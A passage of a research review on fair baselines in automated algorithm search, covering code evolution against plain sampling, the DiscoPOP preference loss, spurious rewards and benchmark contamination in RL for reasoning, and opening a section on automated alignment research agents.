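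### Equal compute for a rule that people reuse

A fair test of a claim about the search gives every search method the same total budget, as in the tests of NAS against random search. VeLO would then be compared with other ways to use 4,000 TPU-months to find something reusable. One way would be to improve a list like OptList, a fixed list of ten optimiser settings from earlier work, which a user tries in turn. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, OptList did much better than optimisers with only a tuned learning rate. Using VeLO's entire budget to improve such a list would show whether a neural network was the best thing to search for.

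If N tasks share the finished rule, a fair baseline for each task gets C/N of extra tuning, which is that task's share of the search. Applying the same test to each use of the rule would be wrong, because it would give Adam 2.92 million hours of tuning on a single one-hour task, which nobody would do. C/N is about 1,000 hours for 2,900 tasks, enough for the NAdamW search in the table, and about three hours for a million tasks.

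Someone deciding whether to download VeLO today can ignore C, because VeLO has already been trained. They only need to know whether it beats their usual optimiser on tasks like theirs, given the same time and effort. A laboratory deciding whether to train a successor has to count C in full and estimate N realistically.

A reward found for one robot task and one learning algorithm has few later uses across which to divide the compute used to find it. N is therefore close to 1, and the human-written alternative should get nearly the whole search budget.

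## Plain sampling against evolved programs, and a discovered preference loss

Eureka's loop works on any problem whose answer is a program that a computer can score. Researchers call this method code evolution. Its best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has improved bounds on open mathematical problems. Several groups have now compared code evolution with having a language model write many programs independently, a baseline missing from most reward searches.

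### Two baselines without selection

Circle packing shows how code evolution works. The task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A language model writes a program that outputs the circles' centres and radii, and a short program checks that the packing is valid and adds up the radii. The system then picks some earlier programs, balancing high scores against variety, and prompts the model with them to write a better one. AlphaEvolve and two open-source systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, broadly follow this pattern. Some systems of this kind need thousands of lines of code.

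Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods. One of them, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. This is random search over programs drawn from the language model.

Conditioned sampling works in rounds of 20 programs. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs drawn at random from those in the previous round that ran without errors, along with their scores. After ten rounds, the process starts over. A program's score doesn't affect whether it appears in a later prompt, so the method revises programs but doesn't select them by score until the final choice.

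### Nine mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve as the main comparison, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for language model calls. All methods used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompt, which included as little expert knowledge as possible. Arrows in the table show whether higher or lower is better.

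| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
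| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties. Excluding ties, conditioned sampling won four and lost three, while independent sampling won two and lost five. The results suggest that conditioned sampling performs about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and that ShinkaEvolve has a small edge over independent sampling.

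Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A second run could have changed several of the close results. They did put effort into the ShinkaEvolve baseline, though. They tuned some of its settings after finding that the defaults were not competitive, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

They found similar results on other kinds of task. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, and independent sampling beat it in two. Both baselines needed an extra step in the competitions to debug programs that crashed. Both also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs for each problem.

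### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for circle packing contains a lot of expert advice, including the best known score, suggestions to mix circle sizes and place circles at the corners, and the name of a software package for optimising the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure of the difference. If the two prompts worked equally well, four successes in six runs would still include all three runs with the fuller prompt one time in five.

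The same advice did not help the baselines. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that whoever wrote the prompt had watched ShinkaEvolve fail and written instructions to correct its mistakes. If so, the prompt contains the results of earlier searches, and that work should count toward the search budget along with the $20. Giving every method the same prompt doesn't fully solve this problem, because a prompt developed for one method can make another perform worse.

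The way people set up the problem mattered even more. In the uncertainty inequality, a candidate is a function built from a few standard polynomials, and the search sets how much of each to include. AlphaEvolve used four polynomials and lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the table reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With another $20, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the search space by hand therefore lowered the bound by about 0.004, compared with 0.0002 from searching the old one. Narrow search spaces had also limited the gains from NAS.

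### Choosing agents by noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for scaffolds, programs that make several calls to a language model and combine the answers. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each search scored its candidates by asking each 2024 question three times, and the final test used the 2025 questions. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds, independent sampling tested 50, and an older system called ADAS ran up to 90 evaluations.

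Every scaffold chosen this way did worse on the test than a simple majority vote, which asks the same model each question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. The searched scaffolds lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the two sets of questions, while majority vote lost about 5.

Selection bias could explain the extra loss. The researchers estimate that it takes about 60 attempts at each question to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. Majority vote also lost 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder, so the two effects together would give a drop of about 10 points.

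When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times per question, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, so the two were about equally good. They then changed how independent sampling chose its scaffold, retesting the most promising fifth of its candidates with more attempts per question. This selected a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The better scaffold had already been among the samples, but three attempts per question were not enough to identify it.

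### Repeated runs and equal token budgets

Later experiments supply many of the missing repeated runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, ran three evolution systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 programs per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, the EvoX system ranked last of the three by its average single run but first by its best of 40. Comparing single runs can therefore produce the wrong winner, so the table of nine problems also calls for caution.

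The same team also compared the three systems with 8,000 independent samples per task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that an evolved program takes more computation than a sampled one because its prompt must include earlier programs. On average, an evolved program used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) as an independent sample. Evolution therefore gets about six times as many tokens when both sides produce the same number of programs.

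With equal token budgets, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution is often an artefact of accounting. Their figures give this limited support, because the average lead fell only from 9% with equal numbers of programs to 7% with equal tokens.

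Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference. One system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five at scheduling database transactions, but its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. After the researchers excluded such programs, its lead fell to 2%.

A lead of a few per cent can also matter more than it seems. On circle packing, two of the systems beat independent sampling by 4%. If they scored about 2.636, sampling scored about 2.53. The best packing known before AlphaEvolve scored 2.634, so sampling was far behind by the standards of this problem. The budget also favoured sampling, because it ended at 8,000 samples, when more samples brought little improvement on most tasks but evolution was still gaining.

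Evolution also did better in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Over ten runs of 64 programs each, evolution kept improving, while plain prompting gained little after the first samples. The budgets were matched by number of programs, not tokens, but given that plateau, extra samples might not have closed the gap.

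*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer evolution system against OpenEvolve and two others, with five runs per method and equal spending on language model calls. The new system came first in 15 of 16 combinations of task and model. The main comparison did not include ShinkaEvolve. It also left out sampling from scratch, so it does not measure what evolution adds.

TurboEvolve asks for several different programs in a single reply. On one problem, this gave a result about 5% better than asking for them in separate calls, with nearly the same number of programs tested. A plain sampler could make the same request, so a fair baseline would also ask for several programs at once, but without keeping any of them for later prompts.

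### From preferences to a loss function

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) applied the same loop to a training objective in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write loss functions for training language models on human preferences, and named the one they chose DiscoPOP.

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers, one of which people preferred. The older approach trains a reward model on these choices and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, replaces both steps with a single loss. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the same probability before this training began. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, define

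ρ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

At the start ρ is zero, and it rises as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The DPO loss is

log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

where β is a setting that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss always falls as ρ rises. The quantity βρ acts as the difference in reward between the two answers, so the model learns a reward without a separate reward model.

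DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

(1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s × exp(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ/0.05)).

The weight s rises from 0 to 1 as ρ goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. The table gives both losses for a few values of ρ, with β at 0.05, as in the search.

| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
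| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

The two losses behave alike when ρ is far from zero. But the DiscoPOP loss rises with ρ between −2.37 and 1.44, so a training step on a pair in this range pushes the model towards the rejected answer. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, which is inside this range.

Lu and colleagues suggest that this odd shape may help the model ignore doubtful labels. In one experiment, 1.35% of the training pairs lay in this range, and the two answers in those pairs were much closer in quality than usual. Another loss from the same search, CELL, mixes the same two components in fixed equal parts and has no such bump, so it offers a rough test of the blend. It scored slightly higher than DiscoPOP on the measure used in the search and lower on most of the later ones.

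### How DiscoPOP was chosen

Lu and colleagues began the search by showing GPT-4 several existing losses and their scores. GPT-4 proposed a new loss, a program used it to train a model with seven billion weights, and GPT-4 received the model's score before proposing the next loss. The fitness function was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 also grades the answers from 0 to 10. The search tried about 100 losses. Each training run took about half an hour on eight graphics processors, so the search took roughly 400 GPU-hours.

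Lu and colleagues tested the seven best losses on other tasks. The table shows results for four of these losses and for two models trained with DPO, one that they trained and one released earlier by the developers of the recipe. Every column except MT-Bench gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, as judged by a version of GPT-4. Two of these columns correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

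| Loss | MT-Bench | General questions, against GPT-4 | Same, corrected for length | Against the starting model, corrected for length | Summaries, against human-preferred ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| DPO, released model | 7.810 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 59.9 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 54.4 | 84.7 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 64.1 | 88.5 |
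| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 57.5 | 86.3 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 87.6 |

DBAQL won the search, but it did worse than Lu and colleagues' DPO model in all four other columns. DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out after the further tests because it did consistently well on them and had an unusual form. They had not used those tasks in the search, but they used the results to help choose DiscoPOP, so the tasks are not a held-out test of it.

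DiscoPOP's advantage is also similar to or smaller than the difference between the two DPO models. It led Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by 0.03 on MT-Bench, and by 2.0 and 1.8 points in the two columns corrected for length. The two DPO models differed by 0.08, 1.9 and 3.5 in the same columns. The published error margins reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, because Lu and colleagues did not report repeated runs for each loss.

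DPO also did not get equal tuning. It was run only at the published recipe's β, whereas GPT-4 had about 100 attempts to find a loss that suited that β. The recipe had been built around DPO, which helps the baseline, but some of the discovered losses are little more than adjustments to DPO. PADLL multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when ρ is zero or more and by 0.45 when it is negative. It did about as well as DiscoPOP, so a hundred trials of adjusting DPO might also have matched DiscoPOP.

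Fixing β also seems to have tied the discovered loss to one setting. Lu and colleagues varied β in a further task, where the model had to write positive film reviews. With β from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP balanced writing positive reviews and staying close to the original model better than DPO did. At 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and at 2.5 and above training collapsed.

Lu and colleagues did not test plain sampling in their preference experiments. They did compare searches with and without feedback on an image-classification task, where withholding the scores gave worse results. That supports using feedback in general, but the task took far less compute to score than MT-Bench and may have been less noisy. Eureka's developers had at least tested 32 first drafts on their own tasks. In the preference experiments, testing either 100 independently written losses or 100 settings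 of DPO would have taken about 400 GPU-hours. Retraining the seven finalists with five seeds each would have added about 140.

### Preference losses under equal tuning

More recent studies have compared the many human-designed alternatives to DPO. These studies did not include DiscoPOP, but they give an idea of how much improvement to expect from a new loss.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses equally, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On a summarisation task, models trained with seven of the losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, with DPO at 91.2%. The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. The original ASFT had no β, and adding and tuning one raised its score by 43 points. A study that compared DPO with the original ASFT would have found a very large difference,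 nearly all of it due to β.

On harder tasks with larger models, it did matter whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers, while pointwise losses raise the preferred answer and lower the rejected one separately. With a model of eight billion weights, the four pairwise losses generally did better than the four pointwise ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. DiscoPOP depends only on ρ, so it is pairwise like DPO, and by this account the search did not change the most important feature of the loss.

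Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 alternatives with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. But the test could easily have missed a real gain of one or two points, since even the best alternative's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li also used each loss's default settings, and because of a bug, changing the seed did not change the order of the training data.

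After fixing the bug, Li retrained four of the losses with three seeds each. One of them, IPO, averaged 52.2% against 49.1% for DPO, with standard deviations of only 0.2 and 0.6 points. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance, so changing the loss can probably help on a particular task. It is unclear whether IPO would keep its lead if both losses were tuned equally.

The ranking of losses might also change with the model. SimPO, which uses no reference model, was the worst of the 20 methods at 1.5 billion weights, 11.5 points behind DPO. At seven billion, it scored highest of the five methods Li tested, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. On harder mathematics problems, the five methods tested at the smaller size all scored within 0.54 points of one another. Lu and colleagues ran their whole search on one model with one recipe, so their seven finalists could well have ranked differently on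 another model.

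## Random rewards and weak baselines in training language models to reason

Preference losses such as DPO need people to choose between answers. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can instead check the model's answer and use the result as a reward. In 2025, many groups proposed new rewards that made little or no use of known solutions, and some reported gains close to those from checking answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Spurious Rewards* that assigning rewards at random produced most of the gain from checking.

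### Training on checkable answers

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each earns 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The experiments below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO, which converts each reward r into an advantage:

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

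where the group is all the answers to one problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others have −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, describe the many alternatives. Some groups rewarded answers that agreed with most of the model's other answers, and some rewarded the model for being confident. Others trained on only a handful of problems. Many of the reported gains were on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has seven billion weights and extra training in mathematics.

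### A coin toss as the reward

Shao and colleagues trained this model with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems where the model started at 49.4%, and on the 2024 AIME questions.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
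| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 | – |
| Incorrect | A most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | Heads in a coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Small differences between these rewards may not mean much. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, reported MATH-500 gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards, which is the opposite order.

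The fact that most rewarded answers are right does not explain the effect of random rewards. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. The effect also appeared when the chance of a reward was 0.1%, 30% or 70%. With no rewards, the model did not change, as expected.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, including incorrect ones. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards generally did nothing for the Llama models or made them worse. Two published methods, one based on majority votes and one on a single training problem, also worked on Qwen models but often failed on others, so an experiment on Qwen alone could not show that either works well in general.

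### Existing habits

One explanation is elicitation, in which training brings out something the model could already do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess its output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

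If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%. That 10-point gain is roughly half the gain from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. Making the untrained model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they stopped rewarding answers that contained Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code is therefore part of the explanation, and changes in other habits, such as less repetition, may account for some of the rest.

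In the post, the co-author suggests that elicitation may be typical of small academic experiments, and expects the much larger training runs at leading companies to teach models new behaviour.

### Bias from clipping

Elicitation does not explain why random rewards would strengthen one habit over another, since random advantages should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. In their experiments, once a token's probability had moved more than 20% from its value when the model wrote the answers, clipping blocked updates that would move it further away but still allowed updates that would move it back.

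Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, after which only updates that lower its probability have an effect. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore limit how far this token falls but not how far it rises, so the model becomes even more likely to write what it already tends to write.

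Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping but gave no reliable gain without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not.

Other evidence suggests that clipping is not the full explanation. Some of the runs without clipping reached high accuracy by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping makes a model's output more predictable under spurious rewards, but that this is not enough to improve its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes a rival account in which the bias is too small to carry a signal and the strength of the model matters more. Shao and colleagues nevertheless made clipping their main explanation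 when they revised their abstract in February 2026. The first version had left the mechanism open.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

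Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the gains on MATH-500 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems they had generated. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and the model quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains and that these results ruled out Qwen's mathematical ability as the cause.

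That conclusion is too strong, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The AIME results are a closer comparison. Spurious rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. The 2025 questions may also be harder, so this comparison is imperfect too.

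Later studies still disagree about why spurious rewards can help. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* models how such rewards could help even without contamination.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to study what a model can already do. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model was trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the result depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can therefore matter even when neither the question nor the reward contains useful information. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect the conflicting results to how well each model already suits its task.

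These explanations can all be partly true. Clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen might include both writing code and recalling answers. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### The score before training

A gain also depends on the starting score. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official or standardised results and found that most of the papers' scores were too low. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score in a better evaluation.

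The table shows how much this matters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The scores for the trained models and the filler text are the published gains added to the starting score of 49.4%.

| Model and set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Trained with format rewards | 63.2% |
| Untrained, standardised evaluation | 64.3% |
| Untrained, made to start with Python | 64.4% |
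| Untrained, irrelevant filler text in the prompt | about 69% |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8% |
| Trained with correct rewards | 78.5% |

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that the filler text raised accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Measured against the standardised score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from format rewards disappears.

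This comparison has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of the audit. The better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores, in which case the original gains could survive. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said the trained models were not available as far as they knew. Their main point was that if a different prompt or sampling setting can raise the score as much as training does, the training may not have improved the model's reasoning.

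Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question, made the untrained model much less accurate. Training mostly raised the model's score with the template to what the untrained model had scored without it. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to handle the template. Researchers in NAS had similarly credited architectures with gains that came from the training recipe.

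The weak baseline undermines the claim that random rewards bring out strong reasoning, but the practical warning in *Spurious Rewards* still holds, because a new reward tested with the same prompt on the same model could also look good for reasons unrelated to its content.

### Noise on small tests

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary by chance by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

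Suppose a group tries eight equally good rewards and runs AIME once for each trained model. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring model will look about 7 points better than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a test this small. Averaging over ten seeds would reduce the standard deviation from luck in answering the questions to 1.6 points, but luck in training would remain, because all ten tests would use the same trained model.

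They then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
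| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 are much too large to be noise, so reinforcement learning did improve these scores. But the gains of up to 10 points on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Contamination could also contribute, since Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none of the AIME 2025 questions.

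Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests over a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but the retest found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another version of that model, still showed gains of about 8 points on both years of AIME.

### A reward search with a random control

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied a loop like Eureka's to mathematical reasoning. A language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 reward functions in five rounds of ten, and received the ranked scores of earlier rewards before each new round. Each candidate was added to three fixed base rewards, two for format and one for the right answer. Ahmadi and colleagues tested each candidate by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps and measuring its accuracy on the 1,319 test questions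 of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers then trained the model on combinations of the rewards they had found. The strict scores count an answer only if it is inside the required tags, while the flexible ones also accept a number elsewhere in the text.

| Added to the base rewards | F1 | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, flexible |
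|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.609 | 43.8% | – |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Top five | 0.789 | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five drawn at random | 0.047 | 2.4% | – |

Ahmadi and colleagues chose F1 to balance correct answers against correct format. But they count errors in a way that makes F1 equal to 2a / (1 + a), where a is the strict accuracy, so F1 adds no information beyond strict accuracy.

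The improvement over the base rewards is too large for selection bias to explain. Three training runs of the best combination had a standard deviation of 0.013 in F1. With that much noise, picking the best of 80 equally good candidates would overstate its score by only about 0.03, and the gain was 0.19. The two new runs averaged 0.780, slightly below the 0.795 that had ranked this combination first. But the search ranked rewards on the same test questions used for the final results, so there was no held-out test.

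Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The top three rewards appear much worse than the top five under strict scoring, but the difference disappears under flexible scoring. Ahmadi and colleagues give no flexible score for the base rewards and did not compare any of these results with the untrained model. Both omissions are important in light of the audit by Chandak and colleagues.

### What one random draw can show

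Ahmadi and colleagues conclude from the random control that "the ranked-feedback loop" drives the gain. The control does rule out the simpler explanation that adding any five of these rewards would help. It also shows that a bad addition can overwhelm the three base rewards.

But the result came from a single draw, which included one of the worst rewards in the pool. This reward gave a large bonus for correct answers with no more than 30 words of reasoning. Trained with it and the base rewards, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and then guess, and its F1 was only 0.059. Three of the 50 rewards were disastrous in this way, and only about 28% of random sets of five include any of them. Ten more draws would have taken about eight hours and shown how a typical set performs.

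The scores of the individual rewards better indicate how a randomly chosen reward would perform. In the four rounds for which the paper gives an average, the average F1 was between 0.596 and 0.632, close to the 0.609 for the base rewards alone. The average reward from the search therefore added almost nothing, while the best ones added a lot, so testing candidates and choosing among them was clearly worthwhile.

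The random control cannot show whether feedback helped, because its five rewards came from the same pool as the top five, all written by Kimi K2 with the same feedback. The average F1 rose by 0.036 between the first and last rounds, but replacing one ordinary reward with a disastrous one would lower a round's average by about 0.055. The rise in the median is slightly more convincing. A proper test would have Kimi K2 write 50 rewards without seeing any scores, then rank and combine them in the same way.

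Even random sets of five would have made a stronger baseline if the researchers had tested several and kept the best. They tried seven combinations of the found rewards, and the chance that seven random sets would all include a disastrous reward is about 0.01%.

### Random rewards and random search

The random control in this study used rewards that Kimi K2 had written for a purpose, whereas the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* had no content. The 2026 conference version of that paper recommends spurious rewards as a standard control, and Ahmadi and colleagues could have used one.

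Their best single reward gives between −1 and 3 points based on the number of lines of reasoning, without checking the answer. The control would replace this reward with a random number in the same range, keep the base rewards, and train the model again with several seeds. If accuracy still rose to about 65%, counting lines would not explain the gain. That result seems unlikely, since Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards rarely help Llama models, and so the choice of a Llama model counts in the study's favour.

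A random reward tests whether a reward's content matters, while random search tests whether the search method found a better reward than simpler sampling would have. The line-counting reward could easily beat random numbers and still be no better than the best of 50 rewards that Kimi K2 wrote without feedback.

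## Automated alignment researchers: two studies from 2026

In the experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues, a language model wrote rewards and a fixed program tested and ranked them. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme had language-model agents do the whole job, from choosing what to try and writing the code to running the experiments and deciding what to do next. The agents searched for training methods that make a model better aligned, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend.

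Both studies report that the agents outperformed human researchers. How well this comparison measures the agents' ability depends on how many attempts each side had and what feedback it received.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train models that are better than they are at a task, without being able to check all of the models' answers. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem with two existing models. A small model, the teacher, labels the training data and makes many mistakes. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how far the student surpasses the teacher.

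The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy on test data, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. The value is negative if the student does worse than the teacher. Dividing by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling magnifies noise when that gap is small. One point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were 65%.

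### Nine agents against four known methods

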